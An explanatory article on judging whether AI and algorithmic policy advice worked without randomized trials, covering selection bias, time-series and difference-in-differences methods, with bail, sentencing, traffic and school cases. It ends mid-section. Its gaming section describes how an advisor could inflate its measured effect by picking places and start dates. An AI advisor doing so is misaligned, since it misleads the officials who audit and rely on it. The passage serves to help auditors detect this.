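# How to judge whether AI policy advice worked when there was no randomized trial

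## What an audit of policy advice has to establish

Public bodies now take recommendations from AI systems on matters such as school attendance, traffic signals and bail. An audit of this advice is an attempt to measure what it achieved. The advisor is the AI system being judged, and the adopter is the school, court, city or official that receives a recommendation and decides whether to follow it. The most trusted method is a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the advice or the policy, but usually nobody has run one. Auditors then have to rely on quasi-experiments, which are studies that make comparisons without random assignment. Economists and statisticians have long disagreed about how far to trust them.

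### Advice already in use

In November 2025 the English government set every school a target for attendance. According to the Department for Education's press release *Education Secretary sets roadmap to improve attendance levels*, the targets were "AI-powered" and reflected each school's location, pupil needs and deprivation. The department's official record of the algorithm, *Attendance reports using similar schools*, shows that the AI used gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up many small sorting rules to make a prediction, rather than a language model. The department used the trees to find which characteristics matter most for attendance, then matched each school with the 20 most similar schools. Schools receive a report naming up to three areas to focus on, which they are free to ignore. In *Pupils*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Bailey (2025) confirmed that the comparison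 with similar schools feeds into the target.

Pupils missed 6.93% of sessions over the school year, 0.06 percentage points more than the year before, according to official data reported in *Heatwaves and illness take their toll as annual school attendance falls* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026). *Pupil absence in the 2025/26 academic year* (FFT Education Datalab, 2026), which draws on the registers of about 10,000 schools, also found almost no change. This would be the first year since the pandemic without a meaningful fall in absence.

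The rise in absence is not evidence that the targets failed, because absence might have risen further without them. A heatwave pushed it to about 11.8% in one week of June, and flu came early. A fall would have been just as hard to interpret, because the Department for Education opened 36 support hubs on the day it announced the targets. The targets were also only indicative that year, and they have since changed. The department's *Monitor your school attendance* now describes an improvement that schools should reach by the end of 2028–29.

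Boston has more encouraging numbers. Since 2024, its engineers have taken suggestions from Project Green Light, a Google traffic model that works out signal timings from phone location data and proposes small changes, such as moving five seconds from one phase to another. The city had retimed 114 intersections by May 2025, when Google (2025) announced an expansion. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports that delay fell by an average of 13.5%, based on an evaluation with the traffic analytics firm INRIX. The city's announcement doesn't mention any intersections left unchanged for comparison.

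In the clearest case involving a language model, the US government canceled more than 1,400 humanities grants in April 2025 after officials had used ChatGPT to pick out projects connected with diversity, equity and inclusion. *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) reported that a federal judge held the cancellations unconstitutional in May 2026. The judge ruled on whether the government could lawfully make the cuts, not on whether they achieved anything.

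Courts are adopting language models with little published evidence. Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) reports that more than 60% of the US federal judges who answered a survey had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. Los Angeles County's court has a contract worth roughly $314,000 that includes plans to test Learned Hand, a language-model clerk for judges. The Pulitzer Center reported that the company that makes Learned Hand had not yet published the results of its own tests.

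### The missing half of the comparison

All these cases lack the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people or place without the advice or the policy. Statisticians express it with two potential outcomes for each case. Y(1) is the outcome if the case gets the policy, Y(0) is the outcome if it does not, and the effect on that case is Y(1) − Y(0). A school either acts on a recommendation or does not, so nobody observes both outcomes. Every estimate of an effect therefore relies on a substitute for the outcome that was not observed.

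The table gives attendance, in percent, at six invented schools whose advisor recommends phoning home on the first morning of any absence. It includes the figures that a real auditor could never see.

| School | Followed the advice | Y(0) | Y(1) | Effect | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 94 | 95 | 1 | 95 |
| B | yes | 93 | 95 | 2 | 95 |
| C | yes | 95 | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| D | no | 90 | 92 | 2 | 90 |
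| E | no | 91 | 94 | 3 | 91 |
| F | no | 89 | 93 | 4 | 89 |

An auditor who compares the observed averages finds 95 against 90, a gap of 5 points. The phone calls account for 1 point of it, since A, B and C would have averaged 94 without them. The other 4 points are selection bias, the part of a measured difference that comes from who got the treatment and not from the treatment: even with no phone calls anywhere, the first three schools would have averaged 94 and the other three 90. Writing D = 1 for cases that get the policy and D = 0 for the rest, the general rule is:

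observed difference = average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] where D = 1, plus [average Y(0) where D = 1, minus average Y(0) where D = 0]

The bias can go in either direction. If D, E and F had followed the advice instead, the auditor would have compared 93 with 94 and concluded that phoning parents slightly lowers attendance, even though it had raised attendance in those schools by 3 points.

The same mistake is easy to make with real figures. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of a tool that recommended alternatives to jail for low-risk offenders. About 14% reoffended when the judge agreed with the recommendation, compared with 25.71% when the judge chose jail instead. Jail may have made people more likely to reoffend, or judges may have jailed those who seemed dangerous and would have reoffended more often anyway. The two percentages are compatible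 with either explanation, or with some of both.

### What random assignment does, and why it is often missing

A lottery makes who gets the policy independent of Y(0). The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation (QPIE)* stresses that this holds for unknown differences between groups as well as known ones, which matching cannot guarantee. There are 20 ways to draw three of the six schools above. The resulting comparisons range from −1 to 5 points, and their average is exactly 2, the true average effect across all six. A lottery therefore doesn't systematically err in one direction, but any single draw can still be far off, and only a larger number of schools reduces that risk.

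Governments have ordinary reasons for not running a randomized trial. England's attendance targets went to all schools in the same month. A city has a single street network, and retiming the lights at one junction may push the queue to the next. The law can require equal treatment, and the UK government gives the example of European directives that must take effect across a whole country at the same time. Often nobody asks about results until after officials have followed the advice. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* acknowledged in 2025 that few impact evaluations of AI interventions existed.

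It can be easier to randomize the advice than the policy. For example, a court can randomize whether a judge sees a risk score before deciding bail, though it can hardly randomize the bail decision itself.

### From recommendation to outcome

Researchers did this in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes. The advisor was the Public Safety Assessment, a simple risk score based on nine factors about age and criminal history. The score is combined with some local rules to recommend either demanding cash bail or releasing the arrestee on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The judge saw the recommendation only in randomly selected cases.

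Z is 1 if the judge sees the recommendation and 0 if not. The decision D may depend on Z, and the outcome Y, such as a missed court date, depends on D. We assume that Z can affect Y only through D. This assumption fails if, for instance, a judge tells arrestees about their scores and they behave differently as a result.

The trial shows how weak the first link, from advice to decision, can be. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of the 943 cases where the judge did not see it and in 24.5% of the 948 where the judge did. Showing the recommendation thus moved about one decision in eighteen toward it. Even if each of those changed decisions lowered the chance of a missed court date by 10 percentage points, which is a generous assumption, the advice would lower missed dates by only 0.56 points across all cases. If one arrestee in five misses a date, a trial would need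 about 80,000 cases in each group to detect that difference reliably.

Other courts show the same pattern. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* notes that judges often ignore these tools, and that adopting them has done little to reduce money bail or detention. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI advice to judges, found at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Nearly all of that evidence concerns conventional statistical scores. The review found only one machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board, so its findings may not carry over to a language model that writes out arguments for its advice. A finding of no effect is also ambiguous, because the advice may have been useless, or it may have been good but nobody followed it.

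### Three questions that audits confuse

"Did the advice work?" can mean at least three things, and each has its own counterfactual.

Asking whether advice worked can mean asking whether giving it changed anything. The comparison is then between officials who received the advice, whether or not they followed it, and the same officials without it. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge agreed with the score somewhat more often after seeing it, but made wrong decisions at the same rate as before.

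Asking whether policy advice worked can mean asking whether the adopted policy worked. This compares what happened under the policy with what would have happened without it, regardless of who proposed it. Boston's 13.5% figure is an attempt to answer this question. The Dane County analysis grades each decision by Y(0), what the arrestee would do on a signature bond, so it leaves open whether cash bail prevents anything.

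Asking whether advice worked can also mean asking whether it was better than what officials would have done anyway. The comparison is then with the officials' own plan, which is seldom to do nothing. Boston's engineers carried out 81 conventional retimings in the same fiscal year in which the city announced its Green Light results. In the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*, the city's former chief of streets, Jascha Franklin-Hodge, says that some of the opportunities Google's system found came from broken vehicle detectors or wrongly configured signals, which an ordinary inspection might also have found. If delay at a junction falls by 13% under the advised timing and would have fallen by 12% under the engineers' own, the policy worked, but the advice accounted for only one percentage point of the reduction. A Boston official quoted by Andrews (2024), in *Boston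 uses AI to reduce stop-go traffic by 50 percent*, said he would ultimately like to make this kind of comparison, between the AI timings and plans made in the traditional way. In Dane County, acting on the score alone would have produced more errors than the judge made, notably by demanding bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble. A language model that the researchers tried in the judge's place also did worse than the judge.

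An advisor's accuracy alone is not enough to answer any of the three questions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a tool may predict well but no better than judges do, and that even a tool that predicts better than judges may not improve their decisions when they use it as advice.

### Overlap

Without a lottery, an auditor has to find untreated cases that resemble the treated ones. This requires what statisticians call overlap, which means that for every kind of case, the chance of getting the policy must be strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose an advisor recommends a mentor for each pupil who missed more than 10% of sessions last year and for no one else, and a school follows the advice exactly. For a pupil who missed 25%, the school has no similar pupil without a mentor, so the auditor can only extrapolate from pupils who missed 10% or less.

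The UK government lists "perfect" targeting as an obstacle to evaluation because it can leave no equivalent comparison group. A government would want its advisor to target precisely and adopters to follow the advice faithfully, but together these remove the cases that could show whether the targeting helped.

Some of those cases come back when adopters disobey the advice. When a judge overrides a score, two defendants with the same recorded history may get different decisions. An audit needs this overlap, but selection bias can remain because judges have reasons for overriding. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention some that no algorithm records, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. Defendants with the same recorded history may therefore differ in the respect that moved the judge, and nobody can observe what those who stay in jail would have done if released.

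### Gaming

Gaming means raising the measured effect of advice without raising its real effect, whether or not anyone intends it. As the equation for the six schools shows, an auditor sees only the sum of the real effect and the bias, and an advisor can increase that sum by increasing either one.

An advisor can look better than it is by choosing which schools get its recommendation. In a raw comparison, an advisor that recommended phoning parents at schools A, B and C would appear to be worth 5 points. One that recommended it at D, E and F would appear to do harm, even though phoning parents does three times as much good there.

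English registers leave out sessions when a school is closed, so a closure never counts as absence. FFT Education Datalab notes that the June figures therefore understate how much school pupils missed. If an advisor recommended closing schools on hot days, the recorded absence rate would fall while children lost lessons, and a rule that judged the advisor by that rate would reward the advice. Nothing suggests that any school closed to improve its figures.

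An audit also has to establish how the results were analyzed. In 2024 the headline figure for Boston, a 50% cut in stop-and-go traffic, came from one intersection. The later average across newly retimed intersections was a 20% cut in unnecessary stops. According to the Eno Center for Transportation, the city has acted on recommendations at more than a quarter of its 900 signalized intersections, with an average 13% fall in delay, and reversed the changes at about a third of those locations. It is unclear from the article whether the average includes the reversed changes. If it does not, and if those changes had no effect on average while they lasted, the figure for all the advice Boston tried would be nearer 9%. Google's system also measures the effect of each change and recommends whether to keep it. This is useful to a city with little traffic data of its own, but it means the company that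 gives the advice is also the first to judge whether it worked.

A ministry can choose the wrong advisor even when every advisor is honest. Suppose it tries two. One has a real effect of 2 points and no bias. The other has a real effect of half a point but tends to pick schools that were already doing well, which adds 3 points to its measured effect. The ministry measures 2 points for the first and 3.5 for the second, and renews the wrong contract. Training an AI system on measured results repeats this mistake many times, because each adjustment favors whatever raised the measurement. Luck can also mislead the ministry. If it tried 20 advisors with no real effect and measured each with a typical error of 2 points, the best would appear to have an effect of about 3.7 points on average. A second audit would probably expose the lucky advisor, but not the one that picks schools that are already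 doing well, because it would pick such schools again.

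## Comparing results before and after the advice was followed

The simplest audit compares an adopter's results before and after it followed the advice. A city that retimed its traffic signals in June, for example, can use its own crash records from before June and doesn't need to find a similar city. But adopters tend to act just after a bad spell, when results often improve without help. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from road safety and health policy, where people rather than AI systems chose what to do and when.

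### Projecting the old trend forward

An interrupted time series is a run of regular measurements, such as monthly crash counts, with a known date at which something changed. The auditor fits a line to the measurements before that date and extends it past the date. The extended line stands in for the counterfactual, and the gap between the line and the later measurements is the estimated effect. Segmented regression does this in one equation:

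Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − T)Dₜ + eₜ

Yₜ is the outcome in month t, and T is the month of the change. Dₜ is 0 before the change and 1 from then on. β₀ is the level at the start of the records, and β₁ is the monthly trend before the change. β₂ is the immediate rise or fall at the change, β₃ is the new trend minus the old one, and eₜ is the gap between the actual outcome and the fitted line. If β₂ is −10 and β₃ is −0.5, the city has 10 fewer crashes than projected in the month of the change and 13 fewer six months later.

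Some analysts multiply Dₜ by t instead of t − T. The fitted lines are identical, but β₂ then measures the gap between them at month zero instead of at the time of the change, as *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses* (Wang, Nonzee and colleagues, 2024) explains. If the change came in month 24, the city's β₂ would be +2, and anyone who read it as the change in month 24 would report a rise of 2 crashes instead of a fall of 10. The mistake is common. *Design and statistical analysis reporting among interrupted time series studies* surveyed 153 studies of medicine use, and of the 60 that reported their equation and interpreted its terms, 15 made this mistake.

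Even when the algebra is correct, the comparison relies on a large assumption that the earlier trend would have continued if the advice had not been followed. The speeding crackdown in Connecticut is the classic example of how to question this assumption.

### The Connecticut crackdown

In 1955, 324 people died on Connecticut's roads, more than in any earlier year of that decade. On December 23, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that anyone convicted of speeding would lose their license for 30 days on a first offense and 60 on a second. He enforced this by threatening not to reappoint lenient judges. Deaths fell to 284 in 1956, and Ribicoff said that saving 40 lives, a 12.3% reduction, made the program "definitely worthwhile."

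*The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (Campbell and Ross, 1968) lists six other possible causes of the fall in traffic deaths. One was some other event, such as dry weather or safer cars, though Campbell and Ross found no likely candidate. Another was a decline that had begun years earlier, but Connecticut's deaths had been drifting upward. Publicity about the 1955 toll might have been enough to make drivers careful. The state might also have changed how it counted deaths, but they found no sign of that.

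The last two explanations were harder to dismiss. One was that traffic deaths vary a good deal from year to year. The 1956 fall was less than half the size of the previous year's rise and only slightly larger than the falls of 1952, 1954 and 1958. The other was regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad or good reading to be followed by a more ordinary one. The high toll of 1955 probably led to the crackdown, and a lower figure was likely after such a year whatever the governor did.

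Extending the series to 1959 helped Ribicoff's case. Deaths fell every year after the crackdown, and Connecticut's death rate fell faster than the combined rate of four neighboring states. Regression to the mean can explain a drop from a peak, but it doesn't plausibly explain a gap that keeps widening for three more years. Still, the most powerful statistical test available gave a borderline p-value, between 0.05 and 0.07, and Campbell and Ross concluded that there was no unequivocal proof. A year later, Campbell (1969) said in *Reforms as Experiments* that the crackdown had had some effect beyond regression to the mean.

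### How large the illusion can be

Suppose a city has 1,000 junctions that all average 10 crashes a year, and that yearly counts follow the Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent chance events. The junctions are equally dangerous, but in any one year about 83 of them will have 15 crashes or more. The average count among those is

10 × P(14 or more) ÷ P(15 or more) = 10 × 0.1355 ÷ 0.0835 ≈ 16.2

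Next year the 83 junctions will average 10 crashes again, a fall of about 38% with no intervention. An advisor that had recommended new signal timings there could take credit for preventing more than 500 crashes. A longer follow-up wouldn't expose the error, because it comes from the choice of baseline year. A significance test wouldn't expose it either, because, as Campbell and Ross point out, regression to the mean can easily produce a statistically significant result.

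Real junctions are not equally dangerous, so part of a high count is bad luck and part is real danger. The empirical Bayes method estimates the split. It replaces the junction's own count with a weighted average:

expected crashes = w × (average of similar junctions) + (1 − w) × (the junction's own count)

With one year of data, w = m ÷ (m + V), where m is the average of similar junctions and V is the variance of their true crash rates. If all junctions are alike, V is 0, w is 1, and the auditor learns nothing from the junction's own count. If m is 10 and V is 9, a junction that had 16 crashes would be expected to have about 12.8 the next year. If it then has 12, crashes have fallen by 25%, but only the fall from 12.8 to 12, which is less than 7%, should be credited to the advice.

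### Speed cameras after the correction

Britain ran into this problem on a national scale. Its rules required a camera site to have had a certain number of recent collisions, and evaluators often drew their baseline from much the same years. Critics objected, and two researchers, Mountain and Maher, applied the empirical Bayes method to the 216 urban sites with enough data. Allsop (2010) reports their estimates of how far collisions fell:

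| Urban site | Collisions | Fall after allowing for trend | Fall after also allowing for regression to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera | all with injuries | 18.8% | 16.6% |
| Fixed camera | fatal or serious | 38.9% | 23.5% |
| Mobile camera | all with injuries | 26.0% | 19.4% |
| Mobile camera | fatal or serious | 51.6% | 17.6% |

The correction matters most for fatal and serious collisions because they are rarer, so chance affects each site's count more. The correction removes about two thirds of the apparent effect of mobile cameras on these collisions.

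Allsop thought the correction probably went too far. Mountain and Maher compared camera sites with ordinary urban roads that had similar traffic, but engineers and police had picked the camera sites partly for their history of speed-related collisions, so those sites may well have been more dangerous than average in the long run. In the example above, if the right average for similar junctions were 12 instead of 10, the expected number of crashes at the junction would be 13.7, and the share of the fall credited to the advice would nearly double, to 12.5%. Allsop quotes an analyst who would gladly allow for regression to the mean if given an appropriate mean, but we can't tell from the data which comparison population is right.

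A cruder check, which needs no such population, is to compare the baseline with an earlier period. Some areas could supply figures for the three years before the baseline. Their camera sites had 757 deaths and serious injuries (or, in some areas, collisions causing them) in those years and 910 in the baseline period. Had the sites followed the national trend, the baseline figure would have been about 681, which suggests it was about a third too high. Allsop warns that the areas were not representative.

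The British case is a reason to doubt the size of a claimed effect more than its existence, because speed cameras still appear to work. In Norway, *Safety effects of fixed speed cameras* (2015) found 22% fewer injury crashes near 223 cameras after an empirical Bayes correction. Newcastle University's *Road Safety Enforcement review* (2025) credits mobile cameras in North Yorkshire and York with 36% fewer casualties, after correcting for trend and regression to the mean.

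### When the trend makes things worse

Fitting a trend can give a worse estimate than the plain before-and-after comparison it is meant to improve on if the outcome was already moving toward the crisis that prompted action. Economists call this pattern Ashenfelter's dip, after studies of job training in which trainees' earnings fell shortly before they enrolled, because the people who signed up had just lost a job. Many would have found work again without the training. A plain comparison overstates the effect of training because it starts from temporarily low earnings. A fitted trend overstates it more, because it projects the decline into the future and treats the whole gap between that projection and the recovery as the effect of training.

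*Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design* (Baicker and Svoronos, 2019) checked that design against the results of a lottery. In 2008 Oregon used the lottery to offer places in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Comparing winners with losers showed that winning raised emergency department visits by 0.10 per person, or about 10%. Baicker and Svoronos then analyzed the winners alone as a single time series and found a highly significant fall of 0.28 visits, which was in the wrong direction. A plain before-and-after comparison gave a rise of 0.04, which was in the right direction but too small.

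The winners' visits had been climbing before the lottery and were especially high just before the first draw. Hospitals were probably encouraging patients to sign up at that time, so people who happened to be ill were more likely to enter. Controlling for flu made little difference. Modeling the signup period separately shrank the false effect to a fall of 0.07, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero but still did not match the true effect.

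### Choosing the moment and the place

Campbell distinguished "experimental" administrators, who want to find out whether a reform works, from "trapped" administrators, who have committed themselves to its success and cannot risk an honest answer. He ironically advised the trapped ones to "pick the very worst year, and the very worst social unit." He suggested that the experimental ones work on chronic problems instead of reacting to sudden peaks, and delay the start by a year or two if ordinary variation could explain the expected gain. He also thought officials should commit themselves publicly to solving a problem and have a second policy ready, so that they would not lose their jobs if the first one failed.

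An advisor whose contract or training depends on before-and-after results is in the same position as the trapped administrator. Training on such results would favor recommending action after peaks and at the junctions or schools with the worst recent figures. Such recommendations are hard to tell from good advice, since the worst places are often the ones that most need help.

An advisor that predicts well could distort a before-and-after comparison more than one that predicts poorly. Suppose it can tell that roadworks raised a junction's crash count to 16, and that the true rate is back to 10 now that they have ended. The auditor, who knows only the count, applies the empirical Bayes correction and expects 12.8 crashes. When 10 follow, the auditor credits the advice with a 22% reduction that would have happened anyway. The correction allows only for the bad luck of an average site with that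 count, and the advisor picked a site that had been unluckier.

The choice of start date can also change the result. Suppose a city has 20 crashes every month except June, when it has 26, and the advice has no effect. If the audit counts the advice as starting on June 1, crashes average 20 a month in the six months before and 21 in the six months after, so the advice seems to have raised crashes by 5%. But the advisor might argue that the new timings needed a month to take effect, so the audit should use July 1 instead. June then becomes part of the baseline, and its peak makes the trend line fitted to January through June slope upward. That line projects an average of about 26 crashes a month for the rest of the year. The actual average is 20, so the advice now appears to have cut crashes by almost a quarter. Because allowing for a settling-in period is often reasonable, its length has to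 be set before the results are in.

### Checks

A longer baseline is the easiest protection. If the city's auditor had used 24 months of records instead of six, the single bad June would have affected the trend line much less, and the false reduction would have been about 5% instead of almost a quarter. But very old records can also mislead, because the trend may have changed since.

It also helps to leave out the period that prompted the decision. According to the blog Understanding Uncertainty, a later RAC Foundation report on cameras largely ignored the three years before each installation and compared the results with earlier years. The transport department's head of statistics called the basic approach "straightforward and logical", according to TransportXtra's *DfT endorses new method to measure speed camera impacts*. Transport Scotland would ideally take the baseline from the three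 years after the decision to install a camera, but notes that this rarely happens. It would mean waiting three years to act at a site that officials believe is dangerous.

Auditors can also run a form of placebo test by looking for effects at dates when nothing happened. When Baicker and Svoronos used a computer to search the Oregon data for the sharpest break, they found it at the end of December 2007, just before signup began, and not in March 2008, when the insurance offers started. Other tests found 11 significant breaks before the offers. Because the series breaks so often, auditors cannot use it to attribute any one break to a policy.

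Taking the choice of when and where to start away from the advisor is better than any of these checks. Campbell and Ross observe that a tornado can be studied with confidence because earlier readings did not cause it. A school board can come close to this by setting the start date months ahead, based on the school calendar, and having someone other than the advisor decide which schools go first. The advisor can still recommend what to do.

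### When a single series is enough

Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, rank the interrupted time series among the most powerful quasi-experiments. Its strength depends on the kind of change being studied, which is why the Oregon case seems to contradict that ranking. Italy banned smoking in indoor public places on January 10, 2005. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, analyzed 59 months of hospital admissions for acute coronary events and found a drop of 11%, which barely changed when they adjusted for the seasons. The design suited this case because the ban began everywhere on one day, admissions were fairly stable, and earlier research suggested that the acute risk from smoke fades quickly. That research also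 justified looking for an immediate drop rather than a change in slope. Lopez Bernal and colleagues insist on choosing the expected shape of the effect before seeing the outcomes, because an analyst who picks the best-fitting shape afterward may be fitting noise.

A before-and-after comparison depends most on the change being abrupt because, as Campbell warned, the effect of a gradual reform cannot be told apart from other slow changes. A city that retimes the signals at a few junctions a month will not see the effect in its citywide crash total, though it may see it by lining up each junction's records around its own start date. Even an abrupt change cannot be judged this way if something else that could affect the results happened at the same time. England's attendance targets have this problem because the support hubs opened on the day of the announcement. Records must also be kept the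 same way before and after the change. When a new police chief reorganized the Chicago force, reported petty thefts rose sharply because he had also reformed the record-keeping, while the murder count hardly changed.

Where these conditions hold, the method can give accurate results. Baicker and Svoronos cite a reanalysis of nine trials in health facilities. In eight of them, the time-series result largely agreed with the randomized one. In the ninth, adding a comparison group that had not received the intervention made the two results agree.

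## Comparing places that followed the advice with places that did not

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of advice from that of anything else that changed at the same time. If similar places did not follow the advice, an auditor can use them to estimate how much would have changed anyway. Economists call this method difference-in-differences and have used it to study risk scores in American courts, though those scores came from simple checklists, not language models.

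### Subtracting one change from another

Suppose some school districts follow an advisor's plan for raising graduation rates and others do not.

| Districts | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | 70% | 76% | +6 |
| Did not | 72% | 75% | +3 |

A before-and-after comparison would credit the advice with 6 points, and a comparison of the two groups in the second year would credit it with 1. Difference-in-differences uses the other districts' gain as an estimate of what the adopters would have gained without the advice:

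(76 − 70) − (75 − 72) = 3 points

It doesn't matter that the adopters started 2 points lower, because a constant gap cancels out in the subtraction. What matters is the assumption of parallel trends, which is that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the advice. If Y(0) is again the outcome without the policy, then:

estimate = average effect on adopters + (adopters' change in Y(0) − other districts' change in Y(0))

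If the adopters were already gaining 2 points a year more than the others and would have continued to anyway, the term in brackets is 2 and the true effect is only 1 point.

Auditors usually get the same estimate from a regression:

Y = β₀ + β₁A + β₂P + β₃(A × P) + e

A is 1 for districts that followed the advice, P is 1 for the year after, and e is the part the other terms don't explain. β₀ is 72, β₁ is −2, β₂ is 3, and β₃, the estimated effect, is 3. A regression can include many districts and years and gives a margin of error. But if the adopters were already improving faster, the estimate would be wrong, and adding more districts of the same kind would make the auditor more confident in it without correcting it.

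Regression to the mean can also break parallel trends, since districts that seek advice after a bad year tend to recover anyway. Comparing adopters only with districts that had the same graduation rate the year before can make the problem worse. For example, the adopters might normally graduate 74% of pupils but have had a bad year at 71%, while the matched districts normally graduate 68% and had a good year at 71%. When both return to normal, the adopters gain 3 points and the others lose 3, so advice that had no effect appears to have raised the graduation rate by 6 points. Matching on an average of several years reduces this error.

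### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

In June 2011, a Kentucky law took effect recommending that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. Court staff calculated the risk by adding up points for things like past convictions and missed court dates. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges heard the category over the phone, but not the points, and could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk." The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

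*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) compared Kentucky's courts before and after the law. Judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people released rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes committed before trial also increased. These findings cover the effects of the whole law, which was about 150 pages long. Among other things, it required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors, which could have changed the mix of defendants who appeared before judges.

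*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares low-risk and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, leaving out offenses covered by the citation rule to isolate the recommendation's effect. That left about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges set no money bail in 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk cases. The difference-in-differences estimate is that the recommendation raised this share by 15 percentage points, or by about half.

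The high-risk cases are useful here because their treatment hardly changed. If it had, the estimated effect would have depended on whether the auditor measured change in percentage points or in proportion. Before the law, judges were lenient in 60% of cases with a score of 0 and roughly 16% of those with a score of 14. If an unrelated event had made judges a quarter more lenient with everyone, those rates would have risen by 15 and 4 points, and an auditor measuring in points would have found an 11-point effect where none existed. Since leniency toward high-risk defendants stayed about the same, a general change of this kind can't explain the result.

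Something else that affected only lower-risk defendants in the same month could still explain the result, and a large number of cases doesn't rule that out. There was one such change, because the law made judges consider the risk category, which they had previously been free to ignore. Some judges may therefore have become more lenient because they heard for the first time that a defendant was low-risk, rather than because of the recommendation.

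Albright dealt with this by looking at cases close to the line between moderate and high risk. Before the law, defendants just below the line were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. Afterward, they were 12.7 points more likely. The gap grew by 6.2 points, about 40% of the 16% rate at a score of 14.

Albright next estimated how often judges had used the risk categories before the law required it. At the line between low and moderate risk, the category changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the categories in about 80% of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9). After subtracting the largest effect that hearing the categories in more cases could have had, Albright concluded that the recommendation itself raised the rate of lenient decisions in marginal cases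 by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30–40%.

Albright (2024) lowered the estimated increase for marginal cases from 50% in a March 2024 draft to 40% in the November 2024 version and 30–40% in April 2025. Every version reports that the recommendation mattered.

### Why the judges complied

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gave judges reputational cover. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. If a judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble, nobody can. In Albright's model, a judge demands money when

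(chance of misconduct if released) × (blame for it) > (chance that money bail leads to jail) × (cost of jailing someone)

A recommendation to release reduces the blame for releasing a defendant, so more defendants go free. Albright said in an interview with McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature."

The recommendation seems to have done more than inform judges about risk. Among people accused of misdemeanors who had a score of 0, lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 66%, even though their risk was already obvious and information alone should have made little difference. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) provides some indirect support. It found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk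 defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon after.

But the Kentucky recommendation was also written into law, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it. They may have complied out of respect for the legislature or to save effort, and we can't tell from the data whether they had these motives or feared blame. Any of these motives would lead officials to follow advice that contained no useful information, so a large effect on decisions is not evidence that the advice was good.

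### Sentencing in Virginia

In July 2002 Virginia introduced a statewide checklist to identify the quarter of eligible nonviolent offenders who were least likely to commit another felony. It recommended that judges give them an alternative to jail or prison, or at least a shorter sentence. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

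In a draft paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared how sentences changed for defendants who were eligible for the checklist and those who were not, for example because of a violent conviction. The difference was close to zero, with a small margin of error. The share of eligible offenders convicted of a new felony within three years rose by about 1 percentage point relative to ineligible offenders.

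The checklist did affect judges' decisions, however. Offenders who scored just low enough for a recommendation of leniency were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it. Stevenson and Doleac concluded that judges had become more lenient with offenders who got the recommendation and harsher with those who did not. An auditor who compared only these two groups would have reported that the checklist reduced incarceration, when it had only shifted incarceration from some offenders to others. Comparison with a third group, who never received a score, revealed the shift.

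Judges also had aims that were not built into the checklist. The checklist gave young offenders high risk scores, but judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency. To measure the effect on the young, the 2019 draft used triple differences, which means calculating a difference-in-differences estimate for defendants under 23 and subtracting the estimate for older ones. The checklist raised the chance of incarceration for the young by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had always followed it, the increase would have been 15 points. According to simulations in the published article, always following the checklist would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. The checklist therefore showed no benefit partly because judges did not always follow it.

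A year earlier, Virginia had introduced another checklist, which allowed longer sentences for sex offenders with high scores. After its introduction, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score protected them from criticism if they were lenient. This is similar to Albright's explanation for Kentucky.

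### A Texas county with nobody left to compare

Travis County, Texas, began scoring nearly all defendants on January 14, 2013, which left no comparison group within the county. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) compares defendants booked just before that date with those booked just after it. This cutoff design uses a date in place of a score and is closer to an interrupted time series than to difference-in-differences.

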